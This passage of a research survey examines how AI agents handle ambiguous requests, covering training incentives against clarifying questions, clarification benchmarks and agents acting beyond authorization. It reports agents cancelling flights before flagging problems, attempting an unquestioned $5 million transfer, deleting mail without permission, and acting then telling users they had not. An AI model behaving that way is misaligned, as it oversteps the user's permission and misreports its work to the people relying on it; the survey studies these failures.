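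An agent should check that the whole plan is possible before it takes the first step it can't undo, because noticing a problem late can be as bad as not noticing it. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out. OpenAI's October 2025 rules told a model that can't follow one instruction to say so and then attempt the rest. That works when the instructions are independent, but cancelling a flight without rebooking is worse than doing neither.

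The benchmark measures how often agents recognise a reason to stop, but not how often they propose an alternative or how good it is. An agent that says only "I can't do that" gets the same credit as one that finds a suitable later flight.

### How the options can steer the user

An agent that gives a user a list of options can mislead her even if everything it says is true. By Joshi and colleagues' reasoning, she will assume that there are no options besides the ones it lists. If it lists only deleting her mail, buying an expensive storage plan and sorting 3,000 messages by hand, she may choose deletion without knowing that she could move the mail to a drive.

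The order of the options can matter as well. Suppose half of 1,000 users would archive their old mail after reading both options and half would delete it, but 200 of the 1,000 always take whichever option comes first. If deletion comes first, about 100 people lose mail they would have kept. If archiving comes first, about 100 keep mail they would have deleted, and they can still delete it later. Random order would spread the mistakes between the two groups without preventing them, so it makes sense to list a reversible option first.

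Designers of the planning methods make similar choices when they assign a penalty to each change, since the program picks the excuse with the lowest penalty. If they give "buy storage" a lower penalty than "connect a drive", the program will recommend buying every time. An email provider that sells storage has an obvious reason to set the penalties this way.

To present options neutrally, the agent should include the action the user asked for, unless it can't or mustn't do it, and the option of doing nothing. It should describe every option in the same terms. If the user needs more storage, for example, it should say how much space each option frees, what it costs and what the user would lose. "Free six gigabytes" and "permanently delete 300 messages" can describe the same action, and the user needs to know both. If the agent left out options to keep the list short, it should say so and offer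 to show them.

An AI system can recommend a different plan, provided it gives the reason and mentions any interest its provider has in the user's choice. It should also say when it is answering a different question from the one the user asked. Joshi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to reach a place by the expressway. An expert who knows a faster road should first say that it is a different route, because otherwise the traveller may follow the directions thinking they lead to the expressway.

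## Why language models guess, and how they are trained to ask

A language model can have enough information to tell that a request is unclear and still go ahead without asking. Researchers usually blame training, which often rewards a confident guess more than a clarifying question.

### Why a guess scores better than a question

Most chat models go through RLHF, in which people compare possible replies and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The chat model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) that raters usually see only the conversation so far and the next reply. When that reply is a clarifying question, nobody answers it, so raters can't see whether asking would have helped. They may prefer a complete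 answer even if it rests on a guess.

Suppose raters imagine they typed "Clean up my inbox", and 67% of them want an inbox that is easier to read. They give 10 points to a reply that does what they wanted, 0 to one that doesn't, and 5 to a question. If the model archives old mail, it satisfies that 67% and scores 6.7 on average, so training favours guessing. If the raters also saw the agent act correctly on their answer to the question, they might give the whole exchange 9, and training would favour asking.

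Automatic scoring can have the same effect. If a program gives one point for a correct result and nothing for anything else, deleting the wrong mail scores the same as asking which mail to delete. A guess with even a 20% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than asking.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's requirements first. A language model used to judge helpfulness rated the code higher, although it was wrong. Both replies scored zero on correctness alone. The question scored much higher than the code only when the researchers simulated the next few turns.

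### Testing the explanation

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often models made conversational moves such as asking follow-up questions, and how closely their use of these moves matched people's. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, had no clear effect on the match in Mistral models. The match got worse as preference training continued, with an average correlation of −0.79. In another experiment, preference training made the moves 7% less common on average.

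This suggests that preference training discourages questions, but it doesn't show that the raters' limited view of the conversation is the cause. They might dislike questions even after seeing what follows them.

Poor incentives are probably only part of the problem. Models also have to learn when a question is necessary and what to ask, and telling them to ask doesn't make them good at it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

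### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie tested separately whether models recognise ambiguity and how they respond to it. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they responded to each question, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The researchers ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

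The table shows six of the models. The first four columns are without passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Asked when ambiguous, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
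| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them.

The gap is real, but the models were worse at identifying ambiguity than the recognition rates suggest. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions partly because it called most of the clear ones ambiguous too. Averaging each model's scores on the two kinds of question gives results from 51% to 62%, compared with 50% for random answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Rewarding these models for acting on their own judgments would therefore have produced many needless questions.

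The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But they made eight of the ten models less likely to ask about ambiguous questions, and the other two asked no more than before. Six models also became worse at recognising ambiguity, with GPT-4o's recognition rate falling from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the presence of relevant text as a sign that they can answer. An email agent could make the same mistake after searching a mailbox, because even thousands of messages may not show why the user wants them cleaned up.

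Models also explained ambiguity differently from people. They too often attributed it to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to questions that didn't specify how broad the answer should be. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a list of continents or the site of one battle.

Su and Cardie attribute the models' lack of questions to rewards for answers that look helpful, but they didn't train any models to test this. The models they studied are also several generations old.

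### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang and colleagues changed how training compares a question with an answer. For each request, they simulated several users who each expected a different answer, drawn from datasets in which several people had answered the same question. A model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each question, and the model then gave that user a final answer. The score was the share of users who got what they expected:

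Score = (number of users whose final answer was right) / (number of users)

Suppose four people ask when the football season starts, and three mean American football while one means soccer. A direct answer about American football scores 0.75. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers everyone correctly. If all four meant American football, both replies would score 1, and the researchers broke such ties in favor of the direct answer.

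The models first learned to ask by imitating about 8,000 example questions written by GPT-4. They were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. The table shows F1 on 1,960 test questions. F1 here measures how well a system's answers match the full set of answers users expected.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
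|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model had learned from more than 3.8 million preferences about single replies, but it was much worse at picking useful questions. This is better evidence that looking only at the next reply is part of the problem. However, the simulated users could see the expected answer when they replied. The researchers removed replies that stated it outright, but some may still have contained hints. Any such hints might help explain why asking also improved Llama 2's score on clear questions, from 25.4 to 38.3.

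Learning when to ask was harder. The selective version of Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random.

Wu and colleagues extended this approach to longer conversations. Their training method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the results:

Reward = average of [task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement]

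GPT-4o-mini played users who wanted help with documents, code or mathematics, in tasks built from 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 difficult maths problems. The reward penalises length, which is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model rates engagement. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better training and extra computation.

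The best version of CollabLLM, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, made modest gains. It solved 13.0% of the coding problems and 16.5% of the maths problems. The original model solved 9.3% and 11.0%, and a version prompted to ask questions solved 11.0% and 12.5%.

The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from one of the three assistants. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. But some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

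### Rewarding the information in an answer

Simulating the rest of a conversation takes a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues instead score a question by how much the user's answer raises the probability of the true goal:

Reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

During training, the system has a written description of the goal that is L tokens long. The model calculates how probable that description is with and without the new exchange.

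If the woman wants storage and the agent gives that goal a probability of 0.67, an answer that makes the agent certain of it scores log(1/0.67), or about 0.40, before dividing by L. Not asking scores zero, and asking whether she wants to stop promotions would score only 0.06, because her "no" would raise the probability of storage to 0.71.

In an example from the study, a customer wants to exchange some shoes. Asking how they want to pay reveals a gift card number and scores 0.65. Asking them to confirm the shoes they have already chosen scores −0.05, because the answer adds text but no useful information.

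Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of another agent, using 2,676 examples from simulated conversations. They tested it on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model. When a larger model without this training took the same role, the average was 23.0%.

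One of those agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions and 17.8% with the trained model. Its success rate fell to 13.2% when the researchers instead trained the small model on a language model's ratings of question quality, which suggests that a question can rate well without being useful. The agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when the customer explained everything at the start, so better questions could help only a little. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the agent's 3-point gain there is one or two tasks.

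### Questions before a long research task

A wrong guess wastes more time when an agent spends half an hour reading before it replies. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question users before passing their requests to a research agent.

The researchers started with 50 detailed research requests and the marking criteria for the reports. Language models removed details from each request, then identified other preferences implied by the criteria. For example, a request about companies' use of AI might leave open whether the user cares more about products or internal strategy. The researchers arranged the possible questions for each request in a graph, since some questions make sense only after the user has answered others. Different routes through the graphs produced 371 conversations totalling 2,347 turns.

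Training used these prepared conversations and then new ones with a simulated user. The reward for each question is:

- **Without a penalty:** 2 × relevance + format
- **With a penalty:** −2 × penalty + format

Relevance measures how closely the question's meaning matches something the user wants but hasn't said. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. The penalty grows with each repetition, so a single question that repeats an earlier one gets −3 the first time and −7 the second. In tests with a simulated user, removing the penalties reduced the share of questions that matched a hidden preference from 36% to 13%.

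| Method | Questions that matched a hidden preference | Hidden preferences found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's built-in questions | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's built-in questions | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| CollabLLM | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| IntentRL | 36.4% | 27.5% |

The reports improved too. With OpenAI's research agent, the average score rose from 36.6 without questions to 40.3 with OpenAI's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL. With Google's agent, IntentRL raised the average from 39.4 to 45.3. But the researchers had removed details from these requests. On the original versions, IntentRL raised the score only from 45.2 to 46.8, so people who already write detailed requests have less to gain.

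IntentRL was trained and tested with a simulated user that followed the same rules both times, which may have given it an advantage over the other methods. It also asked questions for nine rounds, more than many real users would tolerate. The reports got worse with twelve rounds.

### Simulated users and real people

All these methods rely on simulated users because training requires thousands of conversations. A simulated user usually has a fixed goal and a complete description of it, while a real person may forget details, change their mind or give up. Even the strict customer that Deng and colleagues simulated has an exact description of its goal.

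*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to cooperate more and give more information at the start. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent doesn't need to ask the question the task was meant to test.

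In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also found that agents' success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were least like real users who spoke Indian English or African American English.

To test whether this affects training, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*). One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another had been fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

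People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a model fine-tuned to imitate real users 58.1% of the time. In automatic tests, using a larger model to train the assistant produced a significantly better one only when that model was fine-tuned on real messages.

CollabLLM did help real people, even though it was trained with a role-playing model. One possible reason is that its simulated users were more realistic than the basic version Suh and colleagues tested with people. In their automatic tests, more realistic role-play produced better assistants, though not as good as those trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Both studies with people used writing tasks and measured overall quality, so they provide little evidence about whether an email agent would learn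 to ask before deleting something.

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were less like real customers than most general models, perhaps because they were worse at following the details of a role.

### When training produces too many questions

Rewarding a model for asking questions can make it ask when it should answer. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. If needless questions and wrong guesses are equally bad, CollabLLM makes better decisions about whether to ask only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

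Too many questions can also make an agent less successful. When Deng and colleagues let their model ask more questions, average success rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that extra conversation distracts the agent. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a model with a fairly high success rate scored badly overall because its conversations went on too long.

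Researchers discourage needless questions by penalising long conversations, as CollabLLM does, or by favouring a direct answer when asking brings no improvement. Li and colleagues' CIGAsk rewards informative answers and adds a separate bonus or penalty based on whether the request was actually ambiguous. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards a model for declining to answer an incomplete question and penalises it for declining a clear one. If requests are wrongly labelled as ambiguous, incomplete or clear, these methods train the model to ask or decline at the wrong times.

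The penalties described here don't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. In the earlier inbox example, finding out what the woman wants is worth 7.9 if deletion is permanent but only 4 if she can restore her mail. Training with the same penalty in both cases doesn't directly teach a model to ask more readily before permanent deletion, unless the training tasks also deduct more for irreversible mistakes.

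## How well current systems find out what was meant

To measure how well an agent finds out what someone wants, researchers have to know the right answer. They usually take a task that agents can already do, remove some of the information, and give that information to a simulated user, normally another language model. The agent has to notice that something is missing and ask for it.

### How the tests work

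Suppose researchers start with the request "Move every message over 10 MB to the bin, except mail from my family." They delete the part about family and run the agent under three conditions:

- **Full information:** The agent gets the original request.
- **Information removed:** The agent gets only "Move every message over 10 MB to the bin" and can't ask anything.
- **Questions allowed:** The agent gets the shortened request but can question a simulated user, who knows about the family mail.

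If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with full information, 30% without it and 60% with questions, then asking has recovered half of the loss:

Share recovered = (with questions − without) / (full information − without) = (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50%

The full-information score shows that the agent can usually do the work once it knows what the user wants. The half that it didn't recover may have been lost because the agent overlooked the gap, asked a poor question, or misused the answer.

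Removing information can also create a different task by accident. "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which is complete and easy to carry out. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by running agents on each shortened request several times. If the agents always fail, the missing detail is critical, but if they always succeed, they can infer it and don't need to ask. *LHAW* discards a request if the agents consistently complete some other reasonable task. The final set has 285 shortened requests, of which 100 involve using software tools, 85 office work and 100 repairing software.

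### How much of the loss questions recover

Pu and colleagues tested models from late 2025. The table shows their results on the tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full information | Information removed | Questions allowed | Share of loss recovered | Questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 0.80 |
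| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 1.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 0.53 |

Three models scored 100% with full information because the researchers chose tasks that those three could solve. GPT-5.2 asked twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5, but both gained 32 points.

The models differed much more on software repair. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full information. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% and gained 4 points. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its score for partly finished work rose by 7 points when questions were allowed, so gains of a few points may be chance.

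Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to find. They used 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, and had experts put three to five gaps in each. A query might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race without saying how quick. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. They tested four models from early 2026:

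| Model | Queries: full information | Queries: questions allowed | Queries: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: questions allowed | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

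These scores are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 found 62% of the gaps in the database queries. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task about 15% of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time, which is the share of tasks it actually solved. An agent can therefore ask a reasonable number of good questions and still fail most of these tasks.

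Ambiguity also makes agents much less accurate when they search the web. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) present DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. Each question is ambiguous or contains a factual error at one to three points. They tested 11 models, most of them from the first half of 2026. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41%. On versions without the ambiguity, they scored 71% and 81%.

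### Noticing the gap and acting on it

In software and search tasks, the most common failure is not asking at all. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents asked questions separately from how good the questions were. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of software problems, and each agent received either the full report or the short one, with a prompt that encouraged questions mildly, moderately or strongly. An agent was right if it asked about a short report or started work on a full one without asking, so guessing at random would score 50%.

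| Model | Right with mild encouragement | Right with strong encouragement | Short reports it didn't ask about, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 74% | 89% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | 60% | 76% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 48% | 52% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 69% | 51% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

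Llama asked about most of the short reports, but only because it asked about nearly every report, including about 93% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts, although it is about as good as Sonnet 4 at repairing software. DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. These are old models, and some later ones ask often, as GPT-5.2 did in the tests by Pu and colleagues.

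An agent may not be able to see a gap until it has started work. In one experiment by Elfeki and colleagues, Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. If it had asked all its questions at the start, it would have missed most of the gaps. Similarly, an email agent has to look at large messages to find that some hold the only copies of family photos.

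Agents often notice a problem and carry on without asking about it, like the chat models that Su and Cardie tested. The benchmark *AGENTABSTAIN* pairs each task that an agent should carry out with one on which it should hold back. In some of these tasks, the problem emerges only during the work. Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of the failures on such tasks, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output. Elfeki and colleagues report that in 45% of the failures they classed as alignment problems, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

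Search agents often respond to ambiguity by searching more. Tao and colleagues compared what happened at ambiguous points when models behaved differently:

| What the model did | Share of points it got right |
|---|---|
| Guessed after little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

More searching usually can't settle which of several films or people the user has in mind, because only the user knows. The models chose when to ask, which weakens the comparison because they may have asked at easier points. An experiment with an earlier search benchmark, InteractComp (2025), avoids this problem by forcing GPT-5 to ask questions, which raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%. Tao and colleagues point out that models could answer some of the InteractComp questions from memory, and that its simulated user gives only two-way answers. Neither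 limitation explains why GPT-5's accuracy doubled when it had to ask.

Telling agents to watch for ambiguity helps less than forcing them to ask. When Tao and colleagues added such a reminder, average F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, but average accuracy rose only from 29% to 34%. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions, but its accuracy fell by about a point.

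Some kinds of problem are easier to notice than others. Search agents were generally better at spotting factual mistakes in the question, probably because the search results contradicted them. They were worse when several people or things fitted a description, or when the user hadn't said how to rank the options, since nothing they found looked wrong. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, models got an average of 51% of pairs right when the problem was a missing detail, but 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. For example, "Clean up my inbox" is ambiguous, and an agent that archives old mail when the user wanted to free up storage won't get an error message.

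### Asking useful questions

A model can ask good questions but far too few of them. In DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, though about 95% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but its questions led to progress only 61% of the time.

Good questions ask for information that the user has and the agent can't find alone. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what was still unclear. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know, while Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds".

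Elfeki and colleagues score questions by F1, with precision as the share of questions that target a real gap and recall as the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%. On database queries, 62% of Opus 4.6's questions were on target. On software tasks, only 28% were. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 69% on software tasks by asking few questions, but it missed three quarters of the gaps. No model had both high precision and high recall in both kinds of task.

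Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. It flagged 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, mostly because the agent had combined several questions into one. The marking may be as much at fault as the agent, since some users would prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions. The language model also found unnecessary questions in 38% of those attempts, which is harder to excuse.

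### People compared with models

Dai, He and colleagues (*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, 2026) tested whether 14 models could identify what a user wanted, without asking them to carry out the task. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which some relevant facts are hidden.) In one example, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy." The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, the researchers ask the model to rank 15 possible products. They do this in a separate conversation so that the model can't use the list to choose its questions. Random guessing would rank the right product first 6.7% of the time.

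With the vaguest requests, the models on average put the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. The models date from around the start of 2026 and include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking questions within about two turns. Dai and colleagues turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it as low as possible. More reasoning helped in DiscoBench, so these models might do better with more of it.

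Identifying the task was a separate skill from doing it. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the original shopping test, in which they knew what the shopper wanted. But when the requests were vague, the models identified between 8% and 54% of the products.

To compare models with people, the researchers had 50 members of the public each take the assistant's place in one conversation. They identified the right product 48% of the time. On the same requests, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 22% to 32%, because these requests were clearer, such as one for a toy for a small child who loves construction vehicles.

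The people had no special training and failed more than half the time, so the task is hard and a model that scores 50% isn't doing badly. The 48% figure is only a rough estimate of human ability because it comes from five products and has a standard error of 7 points, so the lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance. Results varied greatly by product. Most models nearly always identified the dog treats and never identified the travel mug, which people got right 18% of the time.

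People did worse than every model on another score, which rewards ranking the right product highly and deducts a little for each turn. If the researchers calculated it the same way for people, those who didn't rank the right product first placed it about eleventh out of 15 or lower on average, which is worse than a random order would have done. Perhaps they thought hard about their first choice and paid little attention to the rest.

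When given the conversations that people had led, the median model identified the product 49.5% of the time, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had asked the questions. So the models could work out the answer from a good conversation, and their main problem in this shopping test was asking poor questions.

Training may not easily fix this. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on the shopping task. With vague requests, its success rate rose from 15% to 24%, and its rate of confident errors fell from 53% to 19%. But on the five products that people had tried, its score barely changed, from 26.6% to 27.5%. Elfeki and colleagues had more encouraging results with Qwen3 32B, which they trained by rewarding each question that found a gap and penalising each irrelevant or repeated one. Training on database queries also improved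 the model's questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about database queries.

### Using the answer

Once an agent has asked a good question, it usually makes good use of the answer. Two signs of this are the 93% success rate of search agents that asked and the models' success with conversations led by people. In the analysis of faults by Pu and colleagues, the judge found that agents failed to work an answer into the task in 7% to 15% of attempts with questions, depending on the model, and misinterpreted a reply in 8% to 30%.

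Older models had more trouble. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every agent to ask questions before starting, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Haiku did as well as Sonnet 3.5 by this measure although it is much weaker at programming, so using answers well seems to depend on more than general ability.

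Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the relevant files were, then searched for them even after the user had answered. It had apparently learned a fixed procedure for repairing software and followed it whatever the user said. An email agent that did the same might ask which folders to leave alone and then sort through all of them.

### Whether agents are more careful when mistakes matter

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more or fewer questions depending on how Pu and colleagues described the user's situation in the prompt. When the prompt said that the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its score for partly finished work rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid an error, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions therefore raised the score by less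 than half as much per question as the first 124. The model also asked more when the missing detail was critical, so it could tell to some extent which questions mattered.

There is less evidence that agents are more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. About half of the tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN* involve changing something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and the rest only involve getting information. When models should have held back, they did so correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of the others. Three models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

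Agents held back and said why in 60% of the attempts where they should have held back. In 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong, and in 20% they went ahead. In the remaining 3%, they took the action and then told the user that they hadn't or couldn't. These cases are especially harmful because the user has no reason to check.

Newer models aren't always better at this. Liu and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models improved from one generation to the next mainly by getting better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026.

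### Artificial gaps, ideal users and lucky guesses

Real users leave out different things than researchers do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared reports they had shortened with real ones that people had found too vague. The real ones contained more error messages, code and links, from which an agent might be able to work out more. In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test with 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks, two experts rated artificial requests about as natural as real ones from a programmers' website, but a request can sound natural and still leave out more than a real user would.

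How well agents handle a missing detail also depends on how researchers remove it. Pu and colleagues found that agents could have more trouble when a file's name was replaced with "the file" than when the reference was deleted, because the vague phrase led them to assume they knew which file it was. Their final benchmark uses deletion, so it may underestimate how often ordinary vague wording misleads an agent.

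Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people in tests, as they are in training. In the test by Elfeki and colleagues, the simulated user supplies the missing fact whenever a question targets it and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question". Dai and colleagues made their simulated user reveal its wishes gradually. When they removed the gradual disclosure, GPT-5.4's ranking score rose from about 1.0 to 1.2 out of 1.5, so the results depend heavily on how researchers design the user.

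They also checked their simulated user against 75 real people, and models identified the right product about equally often with both (42% and 41%). But the real people were describing things they had already bought, so the check doesn't cover the vaguest requests or users like the woman with the inbox, who may still be deciding what she wants.

Some scoring methods reward lucky guesses. DiscoBench gives credit for passing an ambiguous point even if the model never noticed the ambiguity, although it scores detection separately. Counting the best of three attempts also rewards guessing, because an agent that picks at random between two equally likely readings has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once. In real use, the agent has only one try at an action that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting someone's mail.

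## When agents do more than they were asked

An agent can work out exactly what someone wants and still do something they never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman called Emily who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted emails are only promotions, so Emily loses nothing she needed. The agent understands her purpose and chooses sensible messages, but it wrongly assumes that it can delete them because doing so would help her.

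### Purpose and permission

A better guess at the purpose doesn't correct this mistake and can make it more likely. Suppose the woman with the crowded inbox asks, "What could I delete to free up storage?" The agent is now certain that she wants storage. With the values used earlier, permanently deleting bulky mail is worth 10 to her, more than any other action. The surer the agent is of her purpose, the more reason it has to delete the mail, although she only asked for suggestions and hasn't given it permission to delete anything.

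Designers have reason to treat scope as a limit on what an agent may do, separate from the goal. Suppose a user wants to choose for herself which emails to delete. A full account of what she wants would arguably include that wish, and a designer could add it to the reward function as a penalty for acting without permission. But the agent would then overstep whenever it expected to gain more than the penalty. If the penalty were 5, it would still delete mail for a gain of 10. Some permissions also aren't the user's to give, for example when the mail belongs to her employer.

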